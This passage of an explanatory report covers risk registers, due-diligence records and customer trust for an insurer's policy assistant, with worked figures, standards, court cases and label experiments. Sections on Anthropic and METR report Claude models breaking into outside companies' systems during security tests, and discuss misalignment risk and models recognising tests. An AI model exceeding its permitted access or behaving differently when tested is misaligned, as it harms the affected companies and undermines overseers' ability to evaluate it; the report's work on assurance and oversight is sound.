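On 1 July a new contract excludes slow leaks, and nobody loads it into the assistant's documents. All 20,000 monthly questions about slow leaks now get a wrong answer, which raises the overall error rate to 3.9% and sets off the daily alert. These errors are also more harmful than most, because the assistant tells customers they are covered when they aren't. The insurer estimates that one customer in 50 acts on these answers.

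| Field | Entry on 10 June | Entry on 3 July |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cause | The search step finds the wrong passage, or the model misreads the right one | Also: nobody loaded the new contract |
| Event | The assistant misstates what a policy covers | Unchanged |
| Consequence | Customers skip repairs, other insurance or valid claims, and the insurer pays compensation | Unchanged, but more customers rely on cover they lack |
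| Monthly estimate before controls | 100,000 wrong answers, $500,000 | 118,000 wrong answers, $890,000 |
| Controls | Answers only from policy documents; automatic check that each document is in force | Also: staff answer questions about slow leaks |
| Monthly estimate after controls | 20,000 wrong answers, $100,000 | 38,800 and $494,000 without the new control; 18,800 and $94,000 expected with it |
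| Owner | The head of home claims, by name | Unchanged |
| Indicator | Wrong answers in the daily sample of 1,000 | Also: contract changes with no matching document update |
| Threshold | 35 in a day | Also: one such change |
| Next review | 10 July | 6 July |
| Closing condition | The assistant no longer answers questions about cover | Unchanged; staff hand back slow leaks once the new wording passes a repeat test |

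The number of wrong answers has nearly doubled, but their estimated cost has risen almost fivefold, so an entry that tracked only the error rate would have understated the change. Staff can answer the slow-leak questions only temporarily, because at three minutes per question the work takes about 1,000 hours a month. The figure of 18,800 is a forecast, which the owner should replace with a measurement on 6 July. The June column should stay on file because it is the only evidence of what the insurer believed before the alert.

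The $100,000 in that column looks more precise than it is. The cost would be $40,000 a month if one wrong answer in 500 led a customer to act, and $400,000 if one in 50 did. Recording this range would be more honest and would show the insurer what to find out next. Calling a few hundred customers who received wrong answers would narrow the range much more than another month of grading.

### What NIST and ISO ask for

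NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary and doesn't require a risk register, but a company that followed it would end up with most of one. The *AI RMF Core* (2023) asks organisations to estimate the likelihood and magnitude of each impact they identify, plan responses to the most important risks, and regularly assess whether existing controls work. They should also decide how often to review all this, and should record any risks they cannot measure. They should document residual risks for the companies that buy a system and for its end users, who here include the insurer's customers. The framework does not set an acceptable level of risk.

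A note at the top of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) now says that a White House plan of July 2025 told the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor for comment, called SI Risk Management Framework 2.0. "SI" stands for super intelligence, the term NIST's recent publications use in place of AI.

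ISO 31000 gives guidelines for identifying, analysing, evaluating, treating, monitoring and communicating risks of every kind across an organisation (ISO, 2018). A revision had reached the committee-draft stage by January 2026. ISO/IEC 23894, published in 2023, adapts the same process to AI. Both are guidance, so companies choose the fields and scales in their own risk registers.

### The probability-times-impact grid

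Many organisations rank their entries on a grid with likelihood on one axis and impact on the other. Each axis has five bands, numbered 1 to 5, and a risk's score is the product of its two numbers. Cox (2008) analysed such grids mathematically in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* and found that they can rate a smaller risk above a larger one.

Suppose the likelihood bands are 20 percentage points wide and the impact bands $1 million wide.

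| Risk | Likelihood | Loss | Score | Expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data leak | 39% (band 2) | $3.9 million (band 4) | 2 × 4 = 8 | $1.52 million |
| Outage | 41% (band 3) | $2.1 million (band 3) | 3 × 3 = 9 | $0.86 million |

The outage gets the higher score, although the expected loss from the data leak is 77% larger. The leak is near the top of both its bands and the outage is near the bottom of both its bands, but the scores don't reflect where a risk falls within a band. A company that particularly fears large losses would object to the ranking even more.

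The order can also depend on which end of the scale is called 1. A review of 30 oil-industry papers that promoted these grids found both conventions in use, according to a summary by the Society of Petroleum Engineers. If 1 is the worst band instead of the best, the leak scores 4 × 2 = 8 and the outage still scores 3 × 3 = 9, but the leak now comes first because lower scores are more serious.

Risks of very different sizes can get the same score, which Cox calls range compression. In the lowest cell of this grid, a 1% chance of losing $10,000 and a 19% chance of losing $900,000 both score 1, though their expected losses are $100 and $171,000. Cox calculated that typical grids can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, in some cases under 10%.

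Cox found that grids can be "worse than useless" when frequent risks tend to be mild and severe ones rare. This pattern is common because organisations work hardest to prevent their worst accidents. Suppose a register contains ten risks like the data leak and ten like the outage, and the company can afford to eliminate ten. If it follows the scores, it eliminates the outages and avoids $8.6 million in expected losses. Choosing at random would avoid $11.9 million on average, and choosing by expected loss would avoid $15.2 million.

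Colour-coding the risks in a register can still mislead. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains what follows from a modest requirement, that every risk in a red cell should be larger than every risk in a green one. A cell in the lowest likelihood band includes risks with almost no chance of happening, and so almost no expected loss. It therefore can't be red, however severe the impact. But the same cell also includes a 19% chance of losing $5 million, which few companies would want to rate below red, so the designer has to misrate one of these risks.

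### What defenders say

Julian Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, concedes that risk grids can mislead, particularly when the people using them are inexperienced, biased or pursuing an agenda. Talbot defends them because they keep a workshop on track, direct attention to the largest risks and provoke discussion that is sometimes more useful than the rating. Talbot thinks critics test the grid in isolation from the inputs that people give it in practice.

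A risk grid never misorders two risks when one is in a higher band on both axes, so it can quickly separate the plainly serious from the trivial. It can also reveal a disagreement worth resolving, as when a claims manager and an engineer put the same risk in different bands. That doesn't justify the scores, though, because they could have the same discussion without them. Wolters Kluwer, which sells risk-management software, argues that the time people spend debating whether a probability is a 3 or a 4 would be better spent mapping out accidents and checking that the critical controls are reliable.

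Experiments modestly support using grids to present risks. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* reports two randomised online experiments with 2,699 participants, in which grids were not always better than plain text. Labels that showed the unequal widths of the bands helped people understand the grids. The Winton Centre's *The Risk Matrix* describes a redesigned grid whose cells grow as the risk increases, as in the UK's 2020 National Risk Register. People using it answered 11 of 18 comparison questions correctly. If every question offered two choices, guessing would get about nine right. These experiments tested how well people understood the risks they were shown and did not examine whether companies that use grids have fewer accidents.

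Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, lists 24 problems with risk grids and recommends replacing them with fully quantitative methods. Quinn and colleagues also prefer numbers but accept that they are not always possible, and include a grid in their guidance. They also show a loss exceedance curve, which plots the chance of losing at least a given amount. In their example, an organisation has about a 38% chance of losing $5 million or more in a year.

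The insurer could sensibly use a grid to sort 60 risks in an afternoon, then estimate ranges for those that rank highest. It should also estimate ranges for every risk in the top impact band, whatever its likelihood. It already has the error rate for wrong answers about cover, and replacing that rate with a score of 3 would discard the most useful number in the register.

### Rare failures at a large scale

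Suppose one conversation in 100,000 reveals another customer's claim details. At a million conversations a month, this happens about ten times a month, and the chance of a month without a case is e⁻¹⁰, or about one in 22,000. But someone thinking about a single conversation would call it rare and put it in the lowest likelihood band.

If the likelihood axis instead shows the chance of at least one event this month, these ten leaks go in the same top band as the 20,000 wrong answers about cover. Recording the expected number of events per month avoids both problems.

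Monitoring won't necessarily correct the estimate. In about three months out of four, the insurer's daily samples would contain no leak, and the owner might lower the estimate as a result. Quinn and colleagues also allow companies to leave low-exposure risks out of the register. That decision needs rechecking when usage grows, since a leak expected once a year in a small trial could happen monthly after launch.

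### Risks that share a cause

A register gives each risk its own row, which can make related risks look independent. Suppose the insurer has separate entries for wrong answers from the assistant, wrong letters to claimants and wrong advice from telephone staff, each with a 10% chance of causing a $1 million loss this year. If the risks are independent, the chance of all three losses is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If all three depend on the same policy documents, and only a fault there would cause the losses, the chance is 10%.

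The average loss is $300,000 either way, so adding up the rows gives the right average but hides a hundredfold difference in the chance of losing $3 million. Quinn and colleagues recommend adding a row for such combinations. In their example, a company that lists a website outage and a help-desk outage may need a third row for losing both at once. They also recommend looking for cascades, in which one event triggers another.

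Shared dependence on one model provider matters more as companies merge their risk registers. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a NIST draft, recommends using registers of technology risks as input to a single profile for the whole enterprise. NIST's bulletin announcing the draft, *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), includes AI among the technologies covered. Anyone combining registers from several departments should therefore check how many rows name the same model provider, because an outage or a bad update at that provider could affect them all in the same week.

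A shared cause can also disable a control. The insurer's plan to have staff take over slow-leak questions fails if the staff look up answers in the same outdated documents.

### Controls that exist only on paper

The insurer already had an automatic check that every document was in force, which should have prevented the July episode. The check compared the current date with an end date typed in by staff, but nobody had entered one for the old contract. The check therefore passed the contract every day, and the register listed the check as a working control.

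Such errors greatly affect residual risk. If the insurer assumes that the check catches 95% of outdated documents but it catches only half, ten times as many get through as the register implies. Two controls that each catch 90% let only 1% through if their failures are independent, but as much as 10% if they fail on the same cases.

Quinn and colleagues make this harder to notice by advising that estimates account for both existing and planned controls. A register that mixes the two can show a risk as low months before the planned controls reduce it. The insurer should keep separate estimates for today and for after the planned work, as its July entry does. It should also test its controls as it tests its alerts, in this case by planting an expired document in a copy of the collection.

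### Entries that nobody updates

Registers become outdated because maintaining them is rarely anyone's main job. An entry's owner moves to another department, the review date passes, and the entry still contains last year's error rate. Unless each estimate is dated, readers can't tell an unchanged risk from one that nobody has looked at.

Software can prevent some of this by copying the latest indicator value from the monitoring system into the register every day and flagging any entry whose owner has left or whose review is late. People still have to update the judgements, such as what a wrong answer costs a customer, and they make errors that software won't correct. Quinn and colleagues warn of overconfidence, groupthink and availability bias, the tendency to focus on dangers that come easily to mind. After the July episode, the insurer's staff will probably focus on outdated contracts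 and think less about other risks.

### Whether registers improve outcomes

The evidence that registers reduce harm is thin. *The use of risk registers by project managers* reports interviews with ten construction project managers, who commonly used registers and considered them effective. Their opinions don't show what would have happened without the registers. A project manager quoted in the Project Management Institute's *Don't leave home without it* says that anticipating risks makes success more probable, which is plausible but based on experience rather than a comparison. Cox also found little rigorous research on whether grids improve decisions. None of this work concerns language models.

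A study could test whether risk registers help by randomly assigning similar teams to keep a register or carry on as before, then counting how many faults reached customers and how long each lasted. Comparing companies that keep registers with companies that don't would not settle the question, because well-run companies may be more likely to keep one and may avoid accidents for other reasons.

A single deployer can at least check its own estimates. If it gives each of 40 entries a 10% chance of happening within a year, about four should happen. If 12 do, the estimates are probably too low, or many of the entries share a cause that is missing from the register.

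## The due-diligence record and what it can prove

An insurer can compare its estimates with what happened only if it kept dated records of both. The due-diligence record holds this evidence. It shows what the organisation tested, noticed, decided and corrected. A customer may read the record before signing a contract, an auditor may sample it, and a judge may use it to decide who knew about a fault and when.

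### What belongs in the record

Each kind of evidence supports a fairly narrow claim.

| Item | Claim it supports | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test results | This version gave these answers to these questions on this date | How it answers other questions |
| Version and prompt history | This configuration was live when the customer got the answer | Changes at the endpoint that the provider didn't announce |
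| Monitoring reports | About 2% of answers were wrong in June | Errors that the judge model misses |
| Alerts and responses | Staff knew of a problem by a certain time and did something about it | Problems that set off no alert |
| Review decisions | A named person accepted a risk on stated evidence | Whether the decision was sound |
| Incident reports | These customers received wrong answers | Incidents that nobody noticed |
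| Corrections | Staff changed something and repeated the test | Whether the repair lasted |
| Outside audits | Someone else checked a stated subject on a stated date | Everything outside the audit's scope |

The items are more useful when someone can trace a single answer through all of them. If a customer produces a screenshot from 2 July, the insurer should be able to find the conversation, the prompt and documents in use at that minute, the alert that followed, the manager's decision and the letter to the customer. The logs need shared identifiers to make this possible, and software should write the version history automatically. xAI updated Grok's published prompts by hand, and they were missing an important line.

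It is harder to decide how long to keep these records. In England a customer generally has six years to sue for breach of contract, and someone with a slow leak may not learn that the assistant was wrong until the insurer refuses a claim. But six years of conversations is a large store of personal data. A reasonable compromise is to keep prompts, documents, test results and decisions for all six years, and to delete conversations much sooner unless they relate to a complaint or incident.

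### Following a process and getting good results

In July, the insurer's automatic document check ran every day and passed an outdated contract every time. Suppose an auditor had picked 25 days at random and found that the check ran on all of them. If the check had been skipping 10% of days, the auditor would have had only a 7% chance (0.9²⁵) of finding no skipped days. The sample is therefore decent evidence that the check ran on most days, but not that it caught outdated documents, which only a test with planted ones would show.

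Good results without a process are also weak evidence, because they may not last. A customer can infer little about September from a 2% error rate in June if nobody would notice a change.

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) builds this distinction into a method for outside assessors, whose work it calls "assurance". In the paper's usage, an audit mostly examines results after launch and looks for violations, while assurance also examines how people produced those results, happens throughout a system's life and aims to improve it. The assessor interviews people in six roles, from leaders to affected communities, and collects data, code and documentation. Every topic gets one grade for process and one for outcome, on a scale from "Lagging" to "Industry-Leading". The insurer's document check could have earned a high grade for process and the lowest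 for outcome.

The system as a whole gets one of four grades, and the lowest means the assessor did not have enough access to judge. This is sensible because it stops a company from improving its result by withholding access.

Kim and colleagues tried the method on a document-tagging tool that a private firm had already shut down and on a public agency's housing tool that was still in testing, so neither trial followed a system in live use. They also interviewed six experts, who judged the method after a ten-minute presentation. Kim and colleagues do not claim that better processes cause better outcomes. They say that testing whether the method improves systems would take a randomised study over several years.

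### Four tests of a record

A record is complete if it includes the failures. As with the compatibility gate, a version with a true pass rate of 93% has about a 16% chance of passing a 100-question test that requires more than 95%. If the team can run the test five times and file only the best result, the chance of a pass rises to 1 − 0.84⁵, or 58%. The filed result would be genuine, but a reader could not know about the other four runs.

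Omissions can also be unintentional. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into outside companies' systems during security tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. Staff came across the set in August while assembling files for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, before METR had read anything. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as severe.

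Evidence also has to date from the time it describes, because people who know the outcome remember their earlier doubts differently. A simple safeguard is to compute a hash of each month's files, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character, and send it to an outside party. This proves that nobody has rewritten the files since, but not that they were true when written. When staff find an old mistake, they should add a dated correction and leave the original in place. Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report that a filter had had a gap for eleven months, and it revised an earlier risk rating as a result, according to ai.rud.is's *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Readers can see how far the rating moved only because the older report still exists.

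A reader can check a record only with the underlying data or a way to repeat the test. METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report, which relied on a survey of staff about how they used a model. The review found that Anthropic's summary had counted a missing answer as a "no". Someone with only the summary could not have caught this.

Whether a log counts as independent evidence depends on whom it favours. An insurer's own log is weak evidence that its assistant works well, because the insurer wanted that result and chose the measurements. But it is strong evidence that the assistant failed on 2 July, because the insurer had no motive to invent a failure.

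### Five common documents compared

System cards are the reports developers publish with a new model. They are often detailed, but the developer picks the tests, and most cards describe the model as it was at release.

In 2018 a group at IBM proposed FactSheets, in which the supplier of an AI service would declare the service's purpose, performance, safety, security and origins. The group borrowed the idea from declarations of conformity, in which manufacturers vouch that their own products meet a standard. The proposed questions for suppliers covered drift. The proposal predates today's chatbots. It was also voluntary, and a FactSheet contains only what the supplier decides to declare.

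A company seeking ISO/IEC 42001 certification defines the scope and explains which of the standard's controls it applies. The certificate covers how the company manages AI, not the quality of its models' answers, so a certified company can still have faults that affect those answers. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained a certificate, and in August of that year its servers began sending Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong machines.

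In a SOC 2 report, an independent accountant gives an opinion on a service company's controls. Security is always in scope, while availability, confidentiality, privacy and "processing integrity" (whether processing is complete, valid, accurate, timely and authorised) are optional. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report covers whether they operated over a period, often three to twelve months, and lists the exceptions the accountant found. Even when processing integrity is in scope, the accountant doesn't usually check whether a model's advice about slow leaks is right.

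A third-party evaluation comes closest to testing the model itself, within the limits of the evaluator's access. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) used an API to test the model on 38 of METR's own hardest software tasks. The tasks were meant to give a quick upper limit on the model's abilities, but METR reported that the model did too well for them to provide one. METR based its conclusion partly on a small amount of extra information from Anthropic.

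| Document | Complete? | Written at the time? | Can a customer check it? | Independent? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System card | Developer selects the tests | At release, with occasional updates | Public benchmarks yes, internal tests no | No |
| Supplier's declaration | Supplier selects the facts | Only if the supplier dates and updates it | Only where it includes evidence | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Only within the stated scope | Yes, with yearly audits | Can confirm that it is genuine, but rarely sees the audit findings | Yes, though the company pays |
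| SOC 2 Type 2 report | Only the controls in scope, with exceptions | Covers a past period | Sees the tests and exceptions, usually under a confidentiality agreement | Yes, though the company pays |
| Third-party evaluation | Limited by access and time | Usually | Depends on what the developer redacts | Depends on money, access and control over publication |

For the insurer's purposes, none of these replaces 1,000 graded conversations a day. But the insurer can learn things from a SOC 2 report that it can't learn from those conversations, such as whether a former employee of the provider can still read customers' data.

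### How much providers disclose about use after release

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores large AI developers out of 100 on what they publish. In the 2025 edition, Wan, Klyman and colleagues report that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40. Companies were most secretive about training data, computing power, and the use and effects of their main models after release. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14.

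The fall is partly due to changes in the index. The 2025 edition added indicators on usage data and monitoring and included Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, so the averages aren't directly comparable. The finding about use after release matters more to a deployer, which can't collect that evidence itself. The index also scores disclosure, not quality, so a company could earn full marks for publishing an alarming error rate every month.

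### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes reports on whether its models could cause a catastrophe. These reports cover much rarer and larger harms than wrong answers about insurance, but outsiders have examined them more closely than almost any other safety record in the industry. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, sets out its argument as numbered claims, such as "Expected harm from known misalignment is low", where misalignment means a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend. It also lists limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

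METR had already rejected the evidence in the February report while accepting its conclusion. The report argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR thought the staff survey was too small and too coarse to show much, and objected that the argument left out how far AI might speed up research before fully automating it. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone, but agreed because of evidence that appeared later, including its own tests of the model.

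METR published two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) came out in October. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026) followed in November, together with a longer study of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating.

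| | October | November |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's claim | Risk from misalignment is low | Risk from automated research is low |
| What METR could see | The internal version of the report | The private version, internal data and about fifteen interviews |
| Where METR agreed | Its best guess was also "low", mainly because the models' abilities were limited | Catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low |
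| What METR found inadequate | The evidence could not confidently rule out misalignment, and the methods might miss a higher risk | The models may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold |
| What the public could not see | Examples suggesting that monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

In both reviews, METR agreed with the rating but disagreed about how well the evidence supported it. The disagreement is more useful to a reader than the agreement. If risk is low because the models can't yet do much damage, the rating could change with the next model, whereas a rating based on strong safeguards might last longer.

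The November review also exposed a difference in wording between the public and private versions of the August report, which Brinsa (2026) compares in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate of just under 2 and thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public sentence was defensible as a central estimate, but it left out the possibility that the factor already exceeded 2, which mattered most to anyone watching the threshold. On 10 November Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold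 for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

The longer study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, saying that the details could help other developers go faster. METR had secured the right to say that redactions had occurred and whether they mattered, and it printed a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore tell where evidence is missing, but they can't judge that evidence themselves. Brinsa quotes METR's admission that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Earlier in the year, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic,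 Google, Meta and OpenAI, and stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the text. Access therefore doesn't always require heavy redaction, although data on research speed are probably more commercially sensitive.

METR's independence is also in dispute. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not a meaningful check, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can withdraw its access at will, and the two organisations' employees are too close socially. METR discloses strong social ties between some of its staff and employees of AI companies, and shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to decline the audit.

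Part of this has since changed. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the October review or redacted any passage, but did neither. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would get access similar to that of employees. 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, reports that the new terms cover six people and give the company no veto over METR's risk analysis. METR took no payment for the November study, only free use of the models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). But the access still depends on Anthropic's consent, and the redactions show that Anthropic controls the evidence. METR's willingness to criticise the reports suggests that social ties have not silenced it, though outsiders cannot tell whether those ties have softened its criticism.

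### Proofs of the wrong claim

Some researchers hope to replace trust in evaluators with mathematics. For example, a provider could give a cryptographic proof that a particular model achieved a particular test score, without revealing the model. Paris, Moon and Guo (2026) argue in *Don't Trust the Process* that such methods can undermine accountability. Designers have to simplify a governance problem to make it computable, and a dishonest provider can exploit whatever they leave out. People may then trust the provider more because of a proof that is valid but irrelevant.

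Suppose a provider proves that its model answered 98% of the insurer's test questions correctly. The proof could be valid even if the questions cover last year's contract or the provider had trained the model on them. It also wouldn't establish that customers will get the same model tomorrow.

Proof of a narrow fact still seems useful for settling a dispute about that fact, as long as the contract names the fact and nobody treats the proof as a proof of quality. For example, the signed responses that Ristea and Mavroudis propose would establish which configuration produced an answer, which deployers currently have no good way to find out.

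Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify at all. Cotra, who takes part in METR's investigations but was writing personally, therefore wants outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can, so that competitors can copy good practices and other scientists can judge the evaluators. METR's November study came six weeks later and fell well short of this ideal. Like the previous argument, this one counts against a record that only states a claim and marks it as checked, but Cotra's remedy needs the developer's cooperation as much as any audit does.

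### What business customers ask for

A large customer usually starts due diligence with a questionnaire. Many of the questions can be answered with just a yes, such as "Do you monitor your models for drift?" An insurer choosing a provider would learn more by asking when the last quality alert occurred, how long the fault lasted and what share of requests it affected. A provider that can't answer probably doesn't keep a record of these details.

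Contracts turn some of these questions into duties. A change notice should arrive early enough for the customer to act on it. If the insurer needs a day to run its test questions, a week to review the failures and two weeks to repair its prompt, 14 days' notice is too short and 30 is about right. The clause also has to define a change. It should cover new weights, new filters, changed defaults and anything that the provider's own tests show affects answers. Notice of every alteration would be useless because providers alter their servers constantly.

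Audit rights let the customer, or someone it appoints, inspect the supplier. A provider with thousands of customers can't host thousands of inspections, so it commonly offers its SOC 2 report instead. But the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires insurers and other financial firms to have rights of access, inspection and audit in their contracts with technology suppliers that support critical or important functions. A system that decides insurance claims very likely supports such a function, though a chat assistant may not.

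Incident clauses often cover only security breaches and leaks of personal data. Anthropic's misrouting in 2025 was neither, so such a clause would not have covered it, even though customers got worse answers. The insurer should also ask for notice of confirmed quality faults, with the dates, the affected versions and, where the provider can calculate it, the share of the insurer's own requests that were affected. The contract should also require the provider to preserve the relevant logs, because the insurer can't check a notice if the logs have already been deleted.

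### The record in a legal dispute

In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia decided a case much like the insurer's. Air Canada's chatbot had told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, which the airline's policy did not allow, and Moffatt had a screenshot. Air Canada argued that it wasn't responsible for the chatbot's information, and relied on its contract terms without producing the relevant part. The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and ordered it to pay about C$812. Records of testing and monitoring would have given Air Canada some evidence of the care it had taken, though they would not have made the answer correct.

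Courts apply their own versions of the four tests. US federal courts generally admit a business record if someone with knowledge made it at or near the time, as a regular part of the business, and nothing suggests it is untrustworthy. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld the exclusion of a railway's accident report because its main use was in litigation rather than in running trains. A monitoring log that software writes every night is much more likely to be admitted than a summary that a manager writes after a lawyer's first letter.

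The same log can show that a company ignored a known fault. Suppose the head of home claims had closed the July alert without acting, and the assistant had kept misinforming customers about slow leaks for three more weeks. At 20,000 wrong answers a month, it would have given about 14,000 after the alert. By the insurer's estimate, one in 50 of those, or 280, would have led a customer to act. The insurer could not tell these customers that it hadn't known about the fault, as it could tell those misinformed between 1 July and the alert.

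The risk register would make matters worse. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand proposed that leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. The July entry estimates that having staff answer these questions reduces the expected cost from $494,000 to $94,000 a month. The work takes about 1,000 hours, or $50,000 at an invented wage of $50 an hour. The precaution would cost an eighth of the harm it prevents, and the customers' lawyers could take both sides of the comparison from the insurer's files. Courts don't always reason this way, but few would be impressed by a manager who had read those numbers and done nothing.

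A missing version history can hide a fault for years. In 2006 an engineer at General Motors approved a stronger ignition switch to replace a defective one but kept the old part number. Investigators could not explain why older cars were failing and newer ones weren't until an expert working for a dead driver's family took switches apart in 2013. A provider that changes a model without changing its name creates the same difficulty.

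Writing less down is unlikely to make a company safer, though some companies conclude that it does. Customers keep screenshots, employees testify, and US courts can penalise a party that fails to preserve electronic evidence once it should expect a lawsuit. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and lets courts presume a defect if the defendant refuses to disclose court-ordered evidence. The directive covers injury, property damage and lost data, so a customer whose only loss is a refused insurance claim could not use it.

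Repairing a fault is also less risky than managers may fear, because US federal rules bar a claimant from using a later repair to prove earlier negligence. The claimant can still use the alert that came before the repair. If a manager looked at the evidence in July, restricted the assistant to questions it answered well and recorded the reasons, the insurer can defend that decision even if it later proves wrong.

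## Whether documented assurance makes users and customers trust a system

Companies often justify the cost of testing, monitoring and record-keeping by saying that this work earns trust. The insurer could tell customers about its daily samples in the hope that they will believe the assistant. Believing it would help or harm them depending on how often it is right. A test of the claim therefore has to measure separately what people think of a system, what they do with it and how well it works.

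### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

In 1995 Mayer and colleagues defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions because you expect it to do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor or control it. *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) applies this definition to AI and divides trust into cognitive trust, a judgement that the system is competent and reliable, and affective trust, a feeling that it is well-meaning and honest. Monitoring can partly replace trust in this sense. A customer who checks every answer against the policy wording hardly needs to trust the assistant, and an insurer that can inspect its provider's logs needs to trust the provider less.

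Trustworthiness consists of the ability, goodwill and integrity of a system and the organisation behind it. People can only act on the trustworthiness they perceive, and a label can quickly change that perception without any change to the system.

Scharowski's dissertation on trust in AI distinguishes trust from reliance, which means acting on a system's output. A customer may say in a survey that she distrusts chatbots and still put off a repair because she read in a chatbot's reply that she was covered. A job applicant has to rely on an employer's screening software whether or not she trusts it.

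Calibrated trust rises and falls with the system's reliability. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) point out that studies often judge calibration from overall trust ratings, with no objective evidence of the system's performance. Without that evidence, researchers can't tell whether a rise in trust is an improvement. According to *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI* (2025), people who overestimate a system may become less vigilant, while those who underestimate it may disregard good answers.

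### Five premises

The claim that a record earns deserved trust depends on five premises:

1. The record is accurate.
2. Customers see it.
3. They understand it.
4. It changes what they believe or do.
5. The change matches how reliable the system is.

The first step depends on how the organisation keeps the record, and the other four depend on people. Losses at each step compound. If 5% of the insurer's customers open its record, half of them understand it and half of those act differently, the record affects about one customer in 80.

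Most experiments in this field test the fourth premise, using certification labels or quality scores. None of the experiments described below showed anyone a monitoring record, meaning a dated history of error rates, incidents and repairs. This matters because an honest record includes failures, which a certification label leaves out.

### Whether people see the evidence

Experiments on labels mostly skip this premise, because the researchers show the label to every participant. Outside the laboratory, customers often ignore documents they could read. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) studied about 48,000 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two shoppers in 1,000 opened the licence agreement, and most of those read just a small part. At that rate, 1,000 to 2,000 people out of a million would open a monitoring report behind a similar link.

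The comparison may be too pessimistic, because a licence agreement is duller than a report on whether a product works. But it explains why researchers have concentrated on labels, which take no effort to find.

### Whether they understand it

In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) showed 12 people in Switzerland the Digital Trust Label, which auditors award to digital services that meet 35 criteria in four categories. Eleven felt that the label's definition of "security" matched what they had in mind. Nine said the same of data protection and eight of reliability, but only two did of "fair user interaction", which covers equal treatment of users and a ban on price discrimination based on their data.

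Some interviewees also noticed that the label does not measure how often a system is right, and warned of "blind trust" without such a figure. The reliability category mostly covers whether the service keeps running, so the insurer's assistant could have met it throughout July while telling thousands of customers that they were covered for slow leaks.

In *In seal we trust?*, Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024) found that participants most wanted seals showing that someone had verified the AI system, but understood that kind of seal least. Research on older certificates for websites and information systems has produced inconsistent results, which Lins and Sunyaev (2023), in *Advancing the presentation of IS certifications*, also attribute partly to users' limited understanding of what a certificate is.

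People can respond strongly to a label without knowing what a system had to do to earn it. In *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2026) randomly assigned green, yellow or red labels to invented smart fridges and voice assistants. Participants read short descriptions of the European Commission's seven criteria for trustworthy AI. Their trust closely followed the colours, even though Pfeuffer deliberately did not tell them how the criteria combined into a colour.

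A monitoring record is hard for customers to interpret. Suppose the insurer publishes its June figures. It could report the same results as "98% of answers were correct" or "20,000 answers were wrong", and few customers would know whether either is normal for an insurance assistant. They would need a comparison, such as the error rate of the telephone staff.

### Labels and stated trust

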